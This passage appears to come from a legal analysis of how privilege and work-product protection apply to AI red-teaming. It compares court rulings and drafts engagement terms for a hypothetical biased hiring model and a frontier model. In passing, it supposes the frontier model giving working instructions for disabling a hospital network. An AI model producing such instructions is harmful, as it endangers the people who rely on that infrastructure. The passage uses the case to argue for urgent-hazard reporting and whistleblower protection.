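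| McMenamins | Outside lawyers | – | No | – | The expert joined internal business discussions | Disclosed |
| Medibank (CrowdStrike, Threat Intelligence) | Outside lawyers | Yes | Yes: specific questions from the lawyers | Yes, and the customers got two reports | The law firm | Privileged |
| Medibank (Deloitte) | Outside lawyers, on managers' advice | – | Only partly | An internal investigation | Board, managers, regulator | Disclosed |
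| FirstEnergy | The company and its board hired law firms | – | Yes: a response to a criminal case | No | Directors; the auditor in part | Protected |

Whether a law firm signed for the expert's work does not explain which companies won and which lost. In all six disputes that ended in disclosure, a law firm had signed for the work or taken over its supervision. Genesco won although its own general counsel hired the expert, and Capital One won on its PwC report under the same arrangement. Capital One lost on its Mandiant report, although Faegre Drinker notes that the bank and its lawyers appeared to follow standard practice when they retained Mandiant. Debevoise thinks courts used to give more weight to direction by outside lawyers and now look harder at what the expert did. The change has not been uniform, since Experian won and Premera lost in the same year.

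The best predictor of whether the protection holds is whether the expert did work that the business would not otherwise have ordered. PwC advised on directors' duties, and Threat Intelligence helped Medibank's lawyers respond to a regulator. By contrast, Mandiant gave Capital One and Premera much the same investigation they had already bought. *Experian* fits this pattern less well, because the judge never explained how a report for the business would have differed.

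A separate business inquiry also helps if it produces findings that an opponent can use. It is not essential, since Experian and FirstEnergy won without one. Capital One had such an inquiry, but its report was too thin to replace Mandiant's.

An existing contract with the specialist is a weaker sign that privilege will fail. Capital One complained that the magistrate judge had given "dispositive effect" to its earlier statement of work, but the district judge rejected that complaint, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*. The contract hurt the bank because it covered the same services the lawyers later requested. Medibank kept privilege over Threat Intelligence's reports despite an existing contract because its lawyers had asked for something new.

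Sharing a report widely usually weakens a company's claim to protection. However, Capital One's PwC report stayed protected and its Mandiant report did not, even though more people saw the PwC report.

#### Labels and budget codes

Calling a document "privileged" seems to have no effect on whether it is. Debevoise quotes the *Premera* judge, who found that Mandiant did the same work after the lawyers arrived, but reported to them and marked its communications "privileged". JD Supra's *Cyber Investigations and Privilege* reports that in *Capital One*, the words "under the direction of Counsel" did not change the work's business purpose. The Australian judge in *Medibank* also gave such phrases little weight.

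Companies still get advice to rely on labels, which can do little more than remind employees not to forward a document. ITLawCo, a consultancy, markets privileged red teaming with a story about an invented company, AyEye. One step in its plan is to "label findings as privileged", and it claims that involving lawyers from the start ensures that the findings stay confidential, which none of these rulings supports. The plan also includes repairs and continuous follow-up testing, which a plaintiff would describe as ordinary engineering.

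The budget used to pay the specialist is slightly better evidence of a legal purpose. The law firm Willkie (2020) lists four factors that counted against Capital One: the description of Mandiant's retainer as "business-critical", the long relationship, the identical services and the wide use of the report. Debevoise therefore advises paying such experts from the legal budget. The developer of the hiring model should do that from the first invoice, since Capital One's later decision to reclassify the expense didn't help. But any company can change a budget code, so a sensible judge would give it little weight if the work looked like ordinary testing.

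The table can't show how much each factor contributed, because the judges applied different tests and the factors tend to occur together. For example, a company that gives its lawyers' expert a narrow question also tends to have another inquiry and to share the report with few people. Companies also hand over some reports without objecting and settle other cases before a ruling, so the disputes that judges decide may be unusually close.

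### The 2024 advice for red teaming

Eichen and colleagues gave the most specific advice on arranging a privileged red-team exercise. They acknowledged in 2024 that no court had ruled directly on privilege for such work, but their best guess was that it would likely apply if a lawyer directed the testing in order to advise on legal compliance and the company then handled the results carefully. Court decisions support some of their main recommendations more than others.

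#### A defined legal question

Eichen and colleagues think the privilege claim is clearest when the test checks compliance with a specific law or looks for outputs that could create liability. One of their examples is testing a hiring system for bias so that lawyers can advise on antidiscrimination law. The rulings on PwC and Threat Intelligence support this advice, as does *Olson*, where a state order gave the lawyer a specific problem to solve.

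*Ackert* is the main decision against their position. They write that an outside expert's work may be privileged if the lawyer needs it to translate technical concepts, but they don't discuss whether finding a failure nobody knew about counts as translation.

#### An engagement letter from outside lawyers

One recommendation is that the engagement letter state that the specialist is helping the lawyers advise on liability. The law firm Clark Hill had letters like that but lost its claim to protection in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021). Judge Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the firm had "papered the arrangement using its attorneys" and that this was not enough.

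The letter is still worth having because it records the specialist's task as of a known date. The law firm should sign it before testing starts and, unlike in the Optus case, before anyone announces the work.

Eichen and colleagues also suggest that outside lawyers do the testing themselves, and call this the clearest path to privilege. *FirstEnergy* gives the suggestion some support, because lawyers conducted the investigation in that case. A law firm that used its own technologists would still face the limits in *Kovel*, and could protect its analysis of the hiring model more easily than its log of prompts and scores.

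#### A different vendor

The advice to avoid the vendor that does the business testing responds to *Capital One*, although Eichen and colleagues cite *Target* for keeping business testing separate from testing done for lawyers. Using a different company is not essential, since the protection held in *Target* even though both teams came from Verizon. Nor is it sufficient, since Clark Hill hired a new vendor but lost the protection because that vendor did the ordinary work.

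Debevoise would let the same vendor do both jobs under separate agreements with different scopes, much as the district judge in *Capital One* suggested.

#### Proof that the lawyers used the findings

Documenting what the lawyers need the specialist for is the most valuable of the recommendations and probably the easiest to neglect. Chipotle and TRW both lost their privilege claims partly because they couldn't show what their lawyers had needed the consultant for.

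Before the specialist starts, the developer's law firm should write down what it needs to know about the hiring model and why it can't work that out alone. Its later advice should explain how the specialist's findings affected the legal conclusion. If a plaintiff challenges the privilege claim, the firm can give the judge the dates and general subjects of these documents and offer the documents for private review. Eichen and colleagues also want the specialist's report to link each result to a legal consequence. That link is more convincing in the lawyer's memo, because a technical specialist who writes about liability may seem to be just adding legal phrases.

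#### A short list of readers

Eichen and colleagues recommend showing the findings only to employees whose jobs directly involve addressing the legal risks, and keeping a record of who received them. *Experian* supports this advice, and *Clark Hill* shows the danger of ignoring it.

Their rule is hard to apply if, for example, the hiring model ranks women lower, because the people who can reduce the legal risk are the engineers who maintain it. The developer could cite *FirstEnergy* to defend the engineers' use of the findings, but in a court that follows *Clark Hill*, a report sent directly to them would look like instructions for fixing the model. The law firm could instead tell the engineers what the law requires them to change and let the product team run its own tests of the fix.

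### Tests the company has already promised or has to run

The largest problem for a frontier developer concerns work-product protection. If a law or a published policy calls for a test, an opponent can argue that the protection doesn't apply because the developer would have run the test even if nobody had been likely to sue. Eichen and colleagues mention that laws such as the EU's AI Act include red-team testing, but they don't address this problem because they discuss attorney-client privilege and not work-product protection.

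The argument that the developer would have run the tests anyway is very strong against work-product protection. A plaintiff suing over the frontier model would show the judge the safety policy and the test report, then ask what the developer had done differently because it expected litigation. The developer couldn't easily answer that it might otherwise have broken its promise to test. Capital One lost its claim to protection because a private contract showed that it would have ordered a similar report anyway. A public promise, or a legal duty such as California's requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments, is even clearer evidence that the developer would have done the work without the prospect of a lawsuit.

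Attorney-client privilege doesn't depend on whether the developer would have run the test anyway. A developer could cite *Kellogg*, where the privilege covered an investigation that regulations required, but in that case the company's legal department was investigating suspected misconduct. A test that the safety team promised, designed and will use to decide on release has a much weaker legal purpose, and its results would also face the objection in *Ackert*.

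The developer's best option is to claim no protection for the test it promised to run. Its safety team runs the test and keeps an ordinary record. The law firm then considers a narrower legal question, such as whether a planned statement about the test would mislead the public, and has its own specialist explain the record.

This separation deals with both objections better than moving the whole test to the law firm would. No policy had promised an analysis of the statement's legal risk, so a judge is less likely to see that analysis as routine. The specialist would also be explaining information that came from the client, much as the accountant in Friendly's opinion did. The developer gives up the chance to withhold the test results, but its privilege claim over them was weak anyway.

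An opponent could still object if the law firm orders the same analysis for every release. *Dominion Dental* shows that lawyers' regular involvement can make their expert's work look routine. The law firm should write a new question for each engagement and skip the engagement when it has no new question. That would make the legal purpose easier to prove, but it would not create work-product protection before anyone expects a lawsuit.

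Better-drafted engagement terms can't solve the whole problem. The Sedona Conference has called for a qualified privilege for cybersecurity documents and rejected an absolute one. The qualified privilege would apply whether or not lawyers had been closely involved in creating the documents. A similar rule for AI would remove much of the reason to commission safety tests through a law firm.

### Drafting the two engagements

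The developer's first draft of the terms for the frontier model might ask the specialist to "test whether the model meets the commitments in our safety policy". That wording would greatly weaken the claim to privilege, because it describes the test the developer promised to run. It also asks for a technical verdict, which is the specialist's advice and not the lawyer's. The law firm has to identify the legal question behind the request. Breaking a voluntary safety policy may not be illegal in itself, but falsely claiming in public to have followed it could be.

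Suppose the product team has already run 10,000 old applications through the hiring model, and the model recommended interviews for 30% of the white applicants and 21% of the Black applicants. The law firm doesn't understand what causes the gap, and it can't judge whether the developer could defend the gap until it does.

Better terms would be as follows:

| | Hiring model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
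| Legal question | Could employers' use of the rankings lead to discrimination claims against the developer? | Would the planned safety statement be false or misleading, and would release breach any legal duty? |
| Specialist's scope | Explain how the model produced the gap in the product team's results. Run further tests only if a lawyer asks in writing and gives a reason. | Explain the safety team's finished evaluation and any differences from the policy. Run none of the promised tests. |
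| Work left to the business | Accuracy tests, routine bias checks and repairs | Every test that the policy or a law requires, repairs, and the decision to release |
| Reporting line | To a named lawyer at the outside firm, who arranges interviews with engineers | The same, with no separate briefing for the board |
| Payment | A fixed fee from the legal budget, whatever the findings | The same; the safety budget pays for the promised tests |
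| Recipients | The law firm, the general counsel and named managers who must act on the legal advice | The law firm, the general counsel and the directors who need legal advice about release |

The managers and directors in the last row would normally get the law firm's advice, not the specialist's full report. Anyone who needs the full report could read it but not print or forward it, as with most readers of the PwC report. The general counsel would keep a list of who reads it and why.

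#### How the hiring claim would fare

The product team's 30% and 21% figures would not be privileged, and the developer would have to disclose them if a rejected applicant sued and asked for them. Suppose the specialist then tells the law firm that most of the gap comes from a penalty for breaks in employment. The developer would have a good claim to privilege over that explanation, because the specialist reached it by interpreting the client's data and the lawyer needs it to decide whether the penalty is defensible.

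New tests would be harder to protect. Suppose the law firm has the specialist give the model pairs of invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. A federal judge in New York would probably follow *Ackert* and order the developer to produce the scores, though *Olson* might protect them in Connecticut. Any plan for retraining the model belongs with the product team.

The position would change if a rejected applicant's lawyer threatened in writing to sue. The law firm could then have the specialist reconstruct how the model ranked that applicant, and could claim work-product protection for the analysis. The claim would be strong if the product team had no reason of its own to study a single application, but weaker if the developer had already promised employers that it would investigate every complaint.

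#### How the frontier claim would fare

The promised evaluation would almost certainly be open to discovery. The claim of privilege for the specialist's explanation of it would be fair, but weaker than the claim for the explanation of the hiring model. An opponent would argue that the directors really wanted a second technical opinion before release. In California, where federal judges look for a communication's primary purpose, emails about the launch date could decide the matter.

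A judge following the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *In re FirstEnergy Corporation* (2025) would be more willing to uphold privilege when directors used legal advice in a business decision. But a launch is weaker evidence of a legal purpose than the subpoenas FirstEnergy received, so the law firm's records would matter more.

The specialist might notice that the safety team never tested whether the model could help someone attack a water system, although the policy promised to cover critical infrastructure. The law firm should then tell the developer that its planned statement would be inaccurate, and the safety team should run the test as part of its own record. The specialist shouldn't run it for the lawyers, because the developer would again be claiming privilege for a test it had publicly promised.

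If the developer is later sued, it should base its defense on the safety team's record. Telling a jury that it honestly believed it had kept its commitments would risk the kind of privilege waiver that OpenAI faced in its copyright suit.

### Terms that give outsiders a reason to trust the work

The developer could publish the specialist's terms of engagement, so that an employer thinking of buying the hiring model can learn something from them even though it can't read the privileged report. A company that claims privilege usually has to show a judge the engagement letter anyway, so the company loses little by writing one that outsiders can read.

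#### Freedom to report bad news

The specialist should be able to put any adverse finding in writing, and the law firm should have no right to have it removed. The firm may correct factual mistakes or disagree in its own memo, but it should keep the first draft. Keeping that draft would also help the developer answer a crime-fraud argument like the one against Meta. If the firm ends the engagement early, the specialist should still be able to submit their findings so far.

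These terms make the developer's own lawyers more likely to hear the truth. They don't help the employer learn it, and the employer can't check whether the firm followed them.

#### A route for urgent hazards

A specialist may find something that can't wait for legal advice. Suppose the specialist studying the frontier model's evaluation sees that a prompt makes the model give working instructions for disabling a hospital's network, and that the safety team has misread the result. The contract should let the specialist send the engineers the prompt, model version, settings and reply immediately, without a lawyer's approval. The specialist can send the law firm a copy at the same time.

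The notice should contain facts and no legal analysis, and the developer should expect an opponent to get it. Disclosure does less harm than the developer may fear, because under *Upjohn* an opponent can already ask about the facts. The larger risk is that a judge will treat regular contact with engineers as proof of a business purpose, as happened to McMenamins. The contract can limit that risk by defining "urgent hazard" narrowly and having the engineers continue the investigation themselves. But if the definition is so narrow that the specialist has to ask a lawyer what counts, the notice won't work in an emergency.

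Reporting the hazard to the police or a regulator is harder, because courts disagree about whether it waives protection. Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025) concludes from *FirstEnergy* that companies should disclose carefully and hold some information back. The developer can give the agency the prompt and the reply while withholding the lawyers' memo. The Sedona Conference wants every American jurisdiction to recognize that giving cybersecurity documents to law enforcement does not waive protection in later civil suits. Until courts or legislators adopt that rule, a factual notice is the safer way to warn an agency.

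#### No bar on lawful whistleblowing

A confidentiality clause could deter a specialist from speaking even when the law allows it. The contract should state that nothing in it prevents a lawful report to a government agency, and that the specialist doesn't have to tell the developer or the law firm first. It should also prohibit withholding payment or future work in retaliation.

Such a clause doesn't give the specialist permission to publish the lawyers' advice. Under the distinction in *Upjohn*, the specialist could report that the frontier model gives attack instructions without describing what the law firm said about liability. In practice the two may be hard to separate, because the specialist learned of the behavior while working for the lawyers. The contract should let the specialist get independent legal advice about what they can disclose, since the developer's law firm can't advise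 both sides if they disagree.

#### A record that outsiders can read

The most useful term requires the developer to keep a complete record outside the privileged file. For the hiring model, the record would include the product team's tests by race and sex, the number of applications, the versions tested and the repairs. For the frontier model, it would include every promised test, including failed attempts. An independent evaluator could then check the work without asking anyone to waive privilege.

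Eichen and colleagues recommend telling regulators and the public as little as possible about a privileged exercise, preferably nothing. That is reasonable advice for protecting the privileged file, but a developer that followed it would look secretive if it had no other record. Keeping a separate record of its tests lets the developer be open about them while keeping its lawyers' analysis private.

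The developer has to avoid moving tests that could embarrass it into the lawyers' file. An employer considering a hiring model could ask the developer for the model's results by race and sex, and for a written statement of whether anyone tested those differences outside the record. If the developer provides detailed accuracy figures but says that only its lawyers have looked at results by race, the employer should run its own test before using the model.
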